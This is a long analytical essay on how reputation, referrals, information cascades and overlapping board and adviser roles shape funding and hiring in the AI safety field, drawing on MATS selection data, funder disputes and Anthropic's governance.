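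Speculation Grants are a form of regranting. If recommenders in the next round support a project that a grantor funded early, the money she gave it returns to her budget. Lightcone Commons has a similar scheme. If a grantor has given a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round assigns to that project goes back to her. Habryka also encouraged donors to enlarge the budgets of grantors whose choices later evaluators rated highly.

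Grantors get their budgets back when later recommenders value the projects they funded, which rewards people who find good projects early. It may also reward guessing what the recommenders will like. A grantor who wants her budget back has a reason to avoid an unusual project that she believes in but the recommenders probably won't. Some grantors fund such projects anyway. In 2025 the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had $235,000 in Speculation Grants, but the recommenders later valued its work at only $85,000.

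### The Green-Lowe census

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for AI safety laws. Coefficient Giving, Longview, Macroscopic and the Long-Term Future Fund declined to fund it, as did reviewers at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In June 2025, when he could no longer pay his staff, he published a census of the people who made AI safety grants at these five funders.

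He searched LinkedIn profiles and official biographies for anyone who had made grants at a philanthropy outside effective altruism, and found nobody. One person had spent a decade as a chief development officer, a job that mostly involves raising money. Three had worked for a few years at ordinary nonprofits, and two had briefly held jobs there unrelated to grants. He left out staff who worked on other causes, such as a Longview grantmaker who had spent ten years funding nuclear security at the Carnegie Corporation.

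Green-Lowe also concluded that funders judged most AI governance grants without formal written criteria. He had spent five years at HomeBase, which ran competitions for homelessness funding in about 30 American counties. Judges scored each application against a published list of criteria, and HomeBase published the scores. A housing programme could earn up to three points for enrolling its clients in health insurance. The AI safety funders sent him letters without scores. Coefficient Giving praised his group's policy thinking but had doubts about its "political aptitudes" and lobbying record. Longview wrote that it knew of more promising projects than its donors could fund. One reviewer at the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted to knowing little about Washington and mainly deferring to people there.

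Green-Lowe sent the five funders a draft a week before publication. Several people offered corrections, but he thought none of them changed his main point. He also reported their reasons for working as they did. One grantmaker feared that applicants would chase explicit targets, for example by holding hundreds of useless meetings with congressional staff. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any good fund had formalised criteria, and said that his fund deliberately chose managers with different principles. Another fund manager had once suggested scoring projects by how much they reduced the risk of catastrophe, but had since decided that such estimates were too hard to get right, so grantmakers mostly had to make "best guess qualitative judgements".

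Some of these defences are weak. Many foundations do publish scoring criteria, as Green-Lowe showed with examples. He proposed letting staff overrule a score if they wrote down why, and estimated that designing and explaining such criteria would cost about half a per cent of the money given. The Long-Term Future Fund already scored applications from −5 to +5, but each score was one overall opinion without listed criteria.

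A better objection is that results are hard to measure. Green-Lowe himself argued that AI governance offers almost no feedback on which grants worked, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that a grant prevented. If so, nobody could check whether a scoring list counted the right things. A list would still show applicants why they lost and make it harder for a reviewer to favour a friend without noticing. But scoring track record would reward people who had already won grants, so written scoring would not remove the advantage of a good reputation.

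The census shows where the grantmakers had worked, and his letters show how little one applicant learned. Neither shows that the grants went to the wrong projects, and he had every reason to think they did.

### When funders copy one another

The Survival and Flourishing Fund published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) so that other donors could act on recommendations beyond what Tallinn was paying for. Mowshowitz wrote that his panel had also copied earlier results. A simple model shows how such copying can mislead everyone even if each funder reasons well.

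Suppose half of all projects are good and half are bad. Several funders consider the same project in turn. Each has a private signal, such as a reference or its own reading of the proposal, that is right 70 per cent of the time. The signals are independent, and each funder sees the earlier decisions but not the reasons for them. A funder approves the project if it is more likely to be good than bad, and follows its own signal if the two are equally likely.

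The first funder follows its own signal. So does the second, because a signal that disagrees with the first decision exactly cancels it. If both approve, both had favourable signals. The third funder then approves even if its own signal is unfavourable, because it has two signals against one. The fourth funder therefore learns nothing from the third's decision, and approves for the same reason. Economists call this an information cascade.

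A bad project gets two favourable signals at the start with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, and then every later funder approves it. It gets two unfavourable ones with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent, and then every later funder refuses it. In the remaining 42 per cent of cases the first two funders disagree, and the third is in the same position as the first was. The probability that funders eventually all approve a bad project is therefore 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.49), or about 15.5 per cent. By the same calculation, funders eventually all refuse about 15.5 per cent of good projects.

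Copying is reasonable for each funder here, since one that relied on its own signal would be wrong 30 per cent of the time. But copying leaves most of the funders' information unused. If eleven of them shared their signals and followed the majority, they would back only 7.8 per cent of bad projects, and adding more funders would lower that figure. In a cascade, extra approvals add no information, so a project that ten funders in a row have approved has an 84.5 per cent chance of being good, the same as after two. An observer who mistook the ten approvals for independent checks would put the chance above 99.9 per cent.

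Real funders differ from the model in ways that could make copying more or less harmful. Their signals are often not independent. If the first two funders rely on the same referee, a bad project passes both 30 per cent of the time instead of 9. Funders also tend to announce grants and keep refusals private, so a later funder may see two approvals and miss three earlier refusals.

Other differences make funders less likely to copy one another's decisions. S-process recommenders read and debate one another's reasons, so one well-informed doubter can change the result. Projects also produce work, which gives later funders new evidence. An approval can even deter the next funder, who may decide that the project now has enough money.

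The model's results also depend on its assumption that half of all projects are good. If only one in five were good, a favourable signal would raise the chance that a project is good to just 37 per cent, and funders following the model's rule would refuse everything. Real funders often support projects that are unlikely to succeed if success would be valuable enough. The model therefore shows how copying could go wrong, but its percentages are not estimates for AI safety. Making such estimates would require finding out how often funders change their minds after seeing another funder's decision.

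### When a donor worries about its own reputation

Grants affect the funder's reputation as well as the grantee's. If a project attracts criticism, some of it falls on the funder, who then has to spend time defending the grant.

In June 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, announced that it would stop funding a handful of smaller areas, which together made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly grantmaking. It would also not expand into new causes in the near term by default. Good Ventures wrote that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, apologised to the grantees for the surprise in a post titled *An update from Good Ventures*. It said its staff had wanted to explore new areas that Good Ventures would not fund, such as research on whether digital minds could deserve moral concern.

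Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, had relied on Good Ventures for much of its work over the previous 18 months. In the forum discussion *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a staff member said the foundation had stopped funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. Another donor, the Navigation Fund, agreed to support the insect work through 2026, but other projects had no secure funding. The staff member guessed that the change had also cost the group significant funding for work on digital sentience.

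Good Ventures said it wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies, ones its leaders believed in and had the time and energy to engage with. Some forum readers took this as a euphemism for fear of bad publicity. Moskovitz replied that "PR" was too narrow a word, because a controversial grant also takes energy to decide on, argue for and defend. He wanted other donors to share that burden, and added that some of these grants had downsides for effective altruism as a whole. One critic pointed out that most of the past year's hostile coverage of the movement concerned areas that Good Ventures was still funding. This suggests that publicity wasn't the whole explanation, unless the foundation was trying to prevent future trouble.

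Habryka thought the effect went well beyond the areas on the list. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (Telleen-Lawton, 2025) summarises his argument from a podcast interview. According to Habryka, Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and this restricted what Coefficient Giving's staff could fund. He said staff did not talk to Good Ventures enough to argue for exceptions, so a project had to be obviously low in reputational risk.

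A grantmaker may avoid controversial projects even if the donor hasn't forbidden them. If she can't ask him about a doubtful case, she has to guess what he would accept. She may lose his trust if she recommends a project that embarrasses him, while few people will notice if she passes over a good one. She therefore has a reason to be more cautious than he requires, and some applicants will miss out on grants that he would have approved. Applicants who expect this may drop controversial plans before they apply.

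The main evidence that it happened is Habryka's account. Telleen-Lawton himself described the episode as "pretty one sided". Coefficient Giving sent a written response instead of a speaker.

In a separate forum discussion, Luke Muehlhauser, who led Coefficient Giving's AI governance grantmaking, confirmed that Good Ventures had told his team it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He added that the boundaries were fuzzy, that his team regularly recommended such work to other donors, and that it had more trouble finding good projects to recommend than finding money for them. A critic replied that other donors declined most of what they were offered and that Good Ventures still supplied about 95 per cent of the money, so founders had good reason to avoid such work. Muehlhauser disputed that share. Coefficient Giving reported that about a fifth of the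 money it directed in 2025 came from donors other than Good Ventures.

Good Ventures later became willing to fund work on digital minds again, and to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work case by case. In 2026 Moskovitz was one of the biggest donors in the first round of Lightcone Commons, the platform Habryka launched. Donors there share the cost of grants, and outside evaluators can choose which projects to fund. This fits Moskovitz's earlier wish to share the burden of controversial grants, though that may not be why he joined.

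## How reputation affects who gets a job

An employer can usually find out more about a person than a grantmaker can about a project, because it can set a test, hold an interview or offer a short contract. These checks take time from senior researchers, who are scarce. Newcomers therefore tend to enter AI safety in stages, and at each stage they collect evidence that makes the next gatekeeper's decision easier.

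### The usual path into paid work

Many people start with an introductory course, such as BlueDot's. As next steps, *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a guide for mathematicians, recommends ARENA for engineering skills and MATS and SPAR for a first research project with a mentor. SPAR is part-time and remote. Many research institutes then offer long fellowships or visits, and a short contract or a job may follow.

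| Step | Who usually selects | Main evidence | What a mentor's word adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory course | Course staff | Written application | Little |
| Skills training, such as ARENA | Programme staff | Coding ability | Little |
| Mentored project, such as SPAR or MATS | Programme staff and mentors | Application, tests, interviews | Helps an applicant stand out |
| Extension, institute fellowship or short contract | Mentor or research team | Work on the first project | An account of how the person works |
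| Job at a nonprofit, government institute or lab | Hiring manager and future colleagues | Past work, work tests, interviews | Information that a short test misses |

People with established careers often skip the early steps. An experienced security engineer or machine learning professor already has colleagues who can vouch for her and published work that shows her ability. These steps matter most to people whose earlier employers and teachers are unknown in AI safety.

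### How MATS chooses its fellows

The best figures on any of these steps come from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of application records from five MATS cohorts. It is not on the programme's own website, so it deserves more caution than an official report, though its writer evidently had access to internal data. These are the numbers for the summer 2026 cohort, from the part titled *How many applicants made it to each stage?*:

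| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Taken further by at least one mentor or team | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or team | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

A language model did the first screen and removed only people who clearly fell short. It then graded the remaining applications against written criteria. For the largest track, experimental research, half of the score was for research skills, 35 per cent for technical ability and 15 per cent for soft skills. Mentors then chose among the applicants who wanted to work with them, ranking fewer than one in four.

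This was the first cohort for which MATS reviewed applications centrally. Before that, each mentor or team reviewed its own applicants. Central review gives strangers a better chance of having their applications read, because mentors no longer decide whose to open first. But some of the criteria still favoured people already close to the field. MATS multiplied the research score by 1 if an applicant's experience directly matched the mentors' topics, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. An applicant who scored 80 out of 100 for research skills therefore got 40 points towards her total if her experience was directly relevant and 24 if it was distant. Mentors have only 10 to 12 weeks with each fellow, which gives them good reason to want someone who knows the subject.

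*Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes how MATS asked applicants to rank the risks from AI and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ordering. The analysis recommends keeping this score as a cheap and effective screen, where "effective" means that it helps predict whom mentors will pick. An able researcher who disagrees with the field about which risks matter most would get a low score, and so may some of the people best placed to challenge the field's assumptions.

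### What references and tests predict

Applicants could name two referees. Of all referee types, a referee at an AI safety organisation best predicted whether a mentor would rank the applicant. The analysis recommends pointing out such referees to mentors in future.

*Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* checks whether fellows with particular types of referee went on to do better work. It covers 86 fellows from the previous cohort, whom mentors rated out of 10. The 32 fellows with a referee at an AI safety organisation averaged 7.65, and the other 54 averaged 7.31. Fellows with a referee from academic AI research averaged 7.18, about half a point below those without one. Among the 59 fellows whose references could be compared with reviewers' scores from the application, those scores alone accounted for 18.3 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings. Adding whether a fellow had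 a referee in AI safety did not raise that figure.

Reviewers may already have given applicants credit for their ties to the field, since one of their scores was for motivation to work on AI safety. The data also show only where a referee worked. A detailed letter from a supervisor and a polite one from an acquaintance at the same nonprofit count equally, so the figures don't measure how much a mentor's actual opinion is worth.

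The coding test was even worse at predicting mentors' later ratings. Its scores predicted admission at between 0.70 and 0.78 in three cohorts (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but had almost no relation to those ratings. The analysis concludes that MATS should drop the test or give it less weight. That conclusion may be premature, because mentors rate only the people MATS admitted. Someone who got in with a poor coding score must have been impressive in other ways, so the score can look useless among fellows even if it would separate good applicants from bad ones in the whole pool. The same problem affects the comparison of referees.

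All the information on the application form combined explained 8 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings in one cohort, 34 per cent in the next and 26 per cent in the third. Mentors who liked a fellow tended to rate her highly on everything, so the ratings partly measure general impression. With those limits, the results suggest that an application form reveals only a little about how someone will do on a research project. A mentor who has supervised a fellow for three months knows much more, so an employer has good reason to ask them.

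### Where fellows go next

Mentors for the summer 2026 cohort came from organisations that also hire, including Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, according to MATS's *Summer 2026* page. A fellow may therefore spend three months working for someone who could later employ her or recommend her to a colleague. Fellows can also apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. The acceptance rate for the extension is much higher than for the initial programme, at roughly 80 per cent in recent cohorts, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page.

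In the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked its alumni how the programme had benefited them. They mentioned better research or technical skills 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a reference from a mentor 21 times. Skills were the most common answer, but the three answers that concern reputation were mentioned 75 times in total. The 123 respondents chose to reply, and alumni with good jobs were probably more willing to do so. Respondents also can't know what would have happened to them without MATS.

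MATS now reports that 75 per cent of people who finished the programme before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security. An announcement for its autumn 2026 cohort, sent to an academic mailing list, gave 80 per cent for those who finished before 2025. If MATS counted the same way both times, fewer than 75 per cent of the 2025 graduates work in these fields. They have had less time to find work, and competition for jobs may have grown as more people trained for them. Neither figure shows that MATS led people into these careers, because the programme admits people who already wanted to work in the field and had a good chance of doing so.

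The figures also depend on what counts as safety work. In the 2024 *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, three former fellows said they were working on AI capabilities, which means making models more powerful. Two of them described jobs at Anthropic that involved pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. A fellowship that builds someone's reputation in AI safety can also help them get a job outside the field.

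### Job boards, headhunters and strangers

Someone without a mentor or a friend in the field can still find vacancies on a public job board. 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that came out of effective altruism, runs one that covers AI safety, and also gives free individual advice. Its staff choose which vacancies to list, so an employer's reputation also affects which jobs appear there, but a listing doesn't help the employer judge applicants.

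Headhunters begin with a vacancy and approach people who might fill it, including people who aren't looking for a job. As with Coefficient Giving's founder searches, they can approach only people they have heard of or can find. Careers advisers who introduce clients to employers also provide candidates whom someone has already assessed. Ford reported in Transformer that METR had hired people who used to work at 80,000 Hours and at two of the field's funders. Those jobs make a person known to many organisations.

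Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Ford that choosing people for his new team, Dovetail, was much easier when he already knew an applicant and could send them a message. An applicant he didn't know was "literally a random person from the internet" whom he had to vet from the beginning. He didn't claim that the people he knew were better researchers. In a small team, the person vetting applicants is often also doing research, so vetting strangers leaves less time for research.

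### What a referral is worth

A referral is a recommendation by someone the decision-maker already trusts. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them are suitable. The employer uses a work test, which 80 per cent of the suitable applicants pass and 20 per cent of the unsuitable ones pass. People the employer trusts refer 60 per cent of the suitable applicants they know and 10 per cent of the unsuitable ones. For now, suppose they know everyone who applied.

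| Evidence | Suitable | Unsuitable | Chance that a person in this group is suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Passed the test | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Passed the test and has a referral | 48 | 18 | 73% |
| Passed the test but has no referral | 32 | 162 | 16% |

The test removes most of the unsuitable applicants, but there were nine times as many of them, so they still outnumber the suitable ones who pass. Requiring a referral then removes 90 per cent of the remaining unsuitable applicants. This calculation assumes that an unsuitable person who does well on the test is no more likely than other unsuitable people to get a referral.

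Now suppose the trusted people know only half of the applicants, and that the two halves are equally able. The employer hires anyone whose chance of being suitable is above 50 per cent. Of the 50 suitable applicants the trusted people know, 24 pass the test, get a referral and are hired. None of the 50 suitable strangers is hired, because a stranger who passes the test has only a 31 per cent chance of being suitable, or 25 per cent if the employer can't tell strangers from people whose acquaintances declined to refer them.

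In this example, two equally able people get different results because one of them knows someone the employer trusts. This happens even though the employer applies the same threshold to everyone and the referrers recommend people honestly.

The employer could give a second test to strangers who pass the first. If the second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated, a stranger who passes both has a 64 per cent chance of being suitable, which is above the threshold. Of the 40 suitable strangers who passed the first test, 32 would pass the second, but the employer would have to test 130 people to find them, and senior staff may not have the time. A short paid contract is a more accurate test but costs far more per person, so few strangers will get one.

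Referrals are also less useful if people give them too freely. If trusted people referred 30 per cent of their unsuitable acquaintances instead of 10, an applicant with both a test pass and a referral would have only a 47 per cent chance of being suitable, and would miss the threshold. An employer who hires a few people on bad recommendations will stop listening to the referrer, so referrers have reason to be careful. This also discourages them from recommending someone who might be excellent but whose ability they are unsure about.

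### Referrals in ordinary labour markets

In *Getting a Job* (1974), the sociologist Mark Granovetter reported that about 56 per cent of the professional, technical and managerial workers he studied in Newton, a suburb of Boston, had found their jobs through personal contacts. His earlier article *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973) reported that 16.7 per cent of those who found jobs this way saw the contact often, 55.6 per cent occasionally and 27.8 per cent rarely. Granovetter argued that close friends tend to know the same people and hear the same news, while distant acquaintances move in other circles and so hear of jobs that the job seeker may not.

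These percentages come from a few dozen people. Most people also have more acquaintances than close friends, so acquaintances would pass on many job leads even if each acquaintance were less useful. In *A Causal Test of the Strength of Weak Ties* (2022), Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues tested whether weak ties help people get jobs. They randomly varied the new connections that LinkedIn recommended to more than 20 million people over five years. When they measured the strength of a tie by how many contacts two people shared, moderately weak ties led to the most job moves, and the very weakest ties helped less.

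Weak ties probably help people hear about jobs more than they help them get recommended. A distant acquaintance can mention a vacancy at a nonprofit, but an employer in AI safety will want the opinion of someone who has seen the applicant do research.

Experiments on referrals support part of the calculation above. Amanda Pallais and Emily Sands hired workers through an online labour market for *Why the Referential Treatment?* (2016). Referred workers performed better and were less likely to quit than others who looked similar on paper, so the referral carried information that a résumé did not. They did especially well when they worked alongside the person who had referred them, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from the relationship.

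Incentives also affect whom people refer. In an experiment in Kolkata, Lori Beaman and Jeremy Magruder paid participants to recruit others, giving some a fixed fee and others an amount that depended on the recruit's performance. In *Who Gets the Job Referral?* (2012), they reported that participants with performance pay were more likely to bring a co-worker and less likely to bring a relative. Only those who had done well themselves found better recruits. If the same is true in AI safety, a strong researcher's referral is more informative than a friend's, but only if the researcher has something to lose by being wrong.

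*What Do Employee Referral Programs Do?* (2023), by Guido Friebel, Matthias Heinz and colleagues, reports on a grocery chain that introduced referral schemes in randomly chosen shops. Staff departures fell by about 15 per cent. Most of the gain came from employees without a referral, who also stayed longer, and the reason may be that workers like having a say in hiring. A firm that only compared referred workers with the others would have missed this effect.

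Referrals can also exclude able people even when many are available. Beaman, Keleher and Magruder ran a recruitment drive for a firm in Malawi (*Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?*, 2018). Men referred few women, although they could find qualified women when the researchers asked for them. Paying men for a good recruit did not change this. A newcomer may therefore go unreferred simply because her acquaintances didn't think of her.

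Employers can check the work of casual workers, shop staff and survey assistants within days. Research ability takes longer to judge, which should make a good referral more valuable in AI safety and a bad one harder to notice, though none of these experiments tested that.

### Has recruiting widened?

In the comments under Ford's article in Transformer, one reader called most of her criticism a few years out of date. He wrote that programmes had recruited within effective altruism and the rationalist community when most interested people were there, but that most now look outside, and that BlueDot pays for advertisements on LinkedIn. Another reader wrote that the UK AI Security Institute had held a conference for academics and offered them grants, and that MATS had sponsored NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. The autumn announcement on the linguists' mailing list fits this account.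 MATS also uses interviews, coding assessments and work tests, which give people without contacts another way to show what they can do.

The applicant data support the claim that more people are applying to MATS. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, another part of the MATS analysis, reports that completed applications rose from 1,184 for the sixth cohort to 2,210 for the tenth, after a dip to 878 for the seventh. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about a quarter of the latest applicants had applied before, so the number of new people rose by less than the totals suggest. The data don't show whether MATS is reaching more academics. The MATS analysis describes applicants as slowly becoming less formally credentialed, but its education figures for the tenth cohort add up to only 75 per cent.

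MATS had only about 120 places in summer 2026, so more applicants do not mean that more strangers get in. Wider advertising can also make referrals more important. In the example above, suppose advertising brings in so many unsuitable people that only 5 per cent of applicants are suitable. A stranger who passes one test then has a 17 per cent chance of being suitable, and a stranger who passes two has a 46 per cent chance, just short of the threshold. An applicant with one pass and a referral has a 56 per cent chance, which still clears it. Advertising that attracts good candidates would have the opposite effect.

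People from outside technical AI research may also struggle to find mentors who support their methods. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about what stops them from doing research with human participants, such as interviews and behavioural experiments. Some interviewees had supervisors who opposed such work. One doctoral student planned to fit their own questions into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research. Others had to find collaborators by writing to strangers or through student groups. The researchers concluded that mentors act as gatekeepers over which methods people use, and that existing fellowships reflect the field's narrow range of methods. They recommended new fellowship tracks for research with human participants.

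The study isn't about hiring. Seven in ten respondents worked at universities, and most came through one conference, so the sample missed people who had tried and failed to enter the field. Respondents rated each barrier from 0 to 4, and harm to their careers averaged 0.93, compared with 2.6 for lack of time. The interviews show how a mentor can limit what a junior researcher works on, but most respondents did not see their career prospects as the main obstacle.

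In the summer 2026 MATS cohort, 6.4 per cent of applicants to the experimental track received an offer, compared with 3.8 per cent for policy and strategy. Applicants could choose several tracks, and the lower rate may only mean that policy mentors had fewer places. If so, a social scientist who learns about MATS from an advertisement has fewer mentors who could take her on and later recommend her for a job.

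## People who hold roles at several funders, nonprofits and labs

An interlock is a tie between two organisations, created when one person holds a role at both. A referral passes on a single opinion, but someone with two roles can pass on opinions, information and requests at any time. If a funder's adviser also works at a lab, the lab's opinion of a researcher can reach the funder without anyone writing a reference.

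### Kinds of tie and how to count them

Four kinds of tie between organisations matter in AI safety. Shared board members vote and see confidential papers at both organisations. In 2023, Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of OpenAI and of Asana, Moskovitz's software company, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Shared advisers have no vote, but a funder may ask them which researchers to trust. Staff who move between organisations bring their contacts and loyalties but lose their say at the old employer. Staff who are also donors give money earned at one organisation to others, so the recipients have a reason to care how the donors' employer fares.

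The simplest measure of overlap is the number of pairs of organisations that share at least one person. Six organisations form 15 possible pairs (6 × 5 ÷ 2). Suppose Carla has roles at organisations 1, 2 and 3, David at 3 and 4, and Elena at 4 and 5. Carla links three pairs, and David and Elena link one each, so 5 of the 15 pairs are linked and organisation 6 has no links. If Carla gives up her roles, only 2 linked pairs remain. A person with roles at k organisations links k(k − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so someone with roles at five organisations links ten. In a small field, a few people with many roles can account for most of the links.

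News can also travel along a chain, from organisation 1 to 3 to 4 to 5. This table counts the pairs that can still reach each other, directly or through others, after one person leaves:

| Who leaves | Ties left | Pairs that can reach each other |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 10 |
| Carla | 2 | 3 |
| David | 4 | 4 |
| Elena | 4 | 6 |

David and Elena each create one tie, but David's departure does more damage because only he connects organisations 1, 2 and 3 to 4 and 5.

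Such counts give an adviser who takes one phone call a year the same weight as a director. They depend on which organisations are on the list and miss any tie that nobody has disclosed. A tie also shows only that influence was possible. Showing that it happened would require finding a decision that came out differently because of the tie.

### The OpenAI grant and board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit (Open Philanthropy, 2017). It proposed the grant after OpenAI asked about funding for safety research. Under the proposal, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, basic research and serious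 study of future policy problems.

Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant depended more on the partnership than on the money. It hoped to influence OpenAI's approach to safety, get to know leading researchers, and make safety work more respectable and a better career choice. It also offered to connect OpenAI with groups worried about AI risk, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, another of its grantees.

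Both sides gained in reputation. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI benefited mainly from the funder's endorsement, since the money mattered little to it. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy, however, explained the size by saying it thought OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk if transformative AI came within 20 years.

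The grant page also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy said on the page that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two organisations that best fitted its aims, and that it based this judgement largely on its technical advisers' views. If those advisers included Amodei and Christiano, two OpenAI employees helped the funder assess their own employer. Open Philanthropy also consulted other labs and safety organisations.

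Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board could have changed the company's decisions and made Open Philanthropy slower to criticise it, but there is little evidence of either effect. A defender of the grant who had discussed it with Karnofsky later wrote in a forum thread that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to establish what one director changed. The defender also thought OpenAI would have gone ahead without the money and raised more funds sooner.

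Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, according to Fortune (2025). By then the Amodeis had left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. Karnofsky, who had married Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025. Within eight years of Open Philanthropy buying a tie to OpenAI, the funder's former leader was working at a competitor. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned 2026 newsletter article that was otherwise very critical of the arrangement, reported no evidence that his job at Anthropic had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants.

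### Anthropic's directors and trustees

Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. By 2023 Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser was one of the company's four directors. He could learn Anthropic's plans while deciding which policy groups to fund, and those groups might have hesitated to criticise a company whose director controlled their grants. A spokesman told Politico that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his investment back into philanthropy.

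Muehlhauser is no longer on Anthropic's board. The company lists seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, the investor Yasmin Razavi, Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings of Netflix, the former White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to elect a majority of these directors. Anthropic set it up to make the board answer to people with no stake in the company's profits. Trustees serve one-year terms and hold no shares, and Anthropic pays them only for their time. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors in consultation with Anthropic, so a candidate needs a good reputation with the sitting trustees and probably with the company too.

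| Trustee | Main role on joining | Position on 21 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Chair |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the think tank RAND | Left by July 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Left by July 2026 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of the charity Evidence Action | Left in January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US | Left in January 2026 |
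| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | Trustee |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Head of the Carnegie Endowment | Left in August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist, former chair of the Federal Reserve | Trustee |
| Chris Stubbs | Astrophysicist at Harvard | Trustee |

The Trust's first five trustees joined in 2023, and several had ties to Open Philanthropy or effective altruism. Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy. Robinson worked for a charity that housed effective altruist projects, and by the time he left the Trust he was running the Centre for Effective Altruism. RAND had received $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy in April and May 2023, to spend at Matheny's discretion. As a trustee, Matheny could help choose the directors of a frontier lab, and as head of RAND he advised Congress on rules for such labs and recommended licensing. RAND told Politico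 that it had reviewed Matheny's seat for conflicts of interest and that no funder could influence its findings.

The membership has since moved away from that circle. Anthropic (2026) announced the departures of Bahl and Robinson together with Cuéllar's arrival, and Bernanke and Stubbs joined later in the year. Fontaine's think tank had received several Open Philanthropy grants, but none of the four trustees in October 2026 came from an AI safety organisation. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that a fifth seat was vacant.

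Cuéllar had held that seat for about seven months before leaving to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. A trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders. The move does not show that Cuéllar behaved differently as a trustee, but the rules on share ownership don't address this kind of incentive.

The Trust has used its main power to appoint a majority of the board, but it can't choose all of those directors freely. It elects three outright, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. It also nominates a seventh director, whose vote could break a tie, but the board's nominating committee must consent, and the founders are likely to control that committee. Daniela Amodei already sits on it, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a reprinted Reuters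 story. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 per cent of the vote for the remaining seats, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

### METR and the Alignment Research Center

Christiano founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center after working at OpenAI, and the model evaluator METR began as one of the center's projects. Transformer reported that by December 2025 he was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

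Over his career, Christiano has had roles at OpenAI, Open Philanthropy, the Alignment Research Center, Anthropic's Trust and the US government. By the formula above, five roles make ten ties, but he held most of the roles at different times. Only two overlaps are documented, one between OpenAI and Open Philanthropy in 2017 and one between the Alignment Research Center and Anthropic in 2023. A map of the field that ignores dates would show all ten ties, though only one is documented in either year.

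Someone with this history could bring METR's methods into government testing, or give METR's results more weight than those of an organization he didn't know. He would also know better than most officials where those methods fail. Neither effect has been traced to a particular decision. Transformer's sources thought people in the field generally handled such tensions in good faith, but its article argued that the ties at least create the appearance of a conflict of interest.

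METR depends on the companies it tests as well as on its donors. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, and METR has since looked for donors outside the usual network. But OpenAI and Anthropic let it test unreleased models voluntarily, and either could stop. Even with more independent donors, METR would still have a reason to keep the labs' good opinion.

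### Fellows in Congress and federal agencies

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays the salaries of technology fellows who work in government offices and think tanks. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay for staff this way. Horizon's founders started the fellowship while consulting for Open Philanthropy, which set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of fellows.

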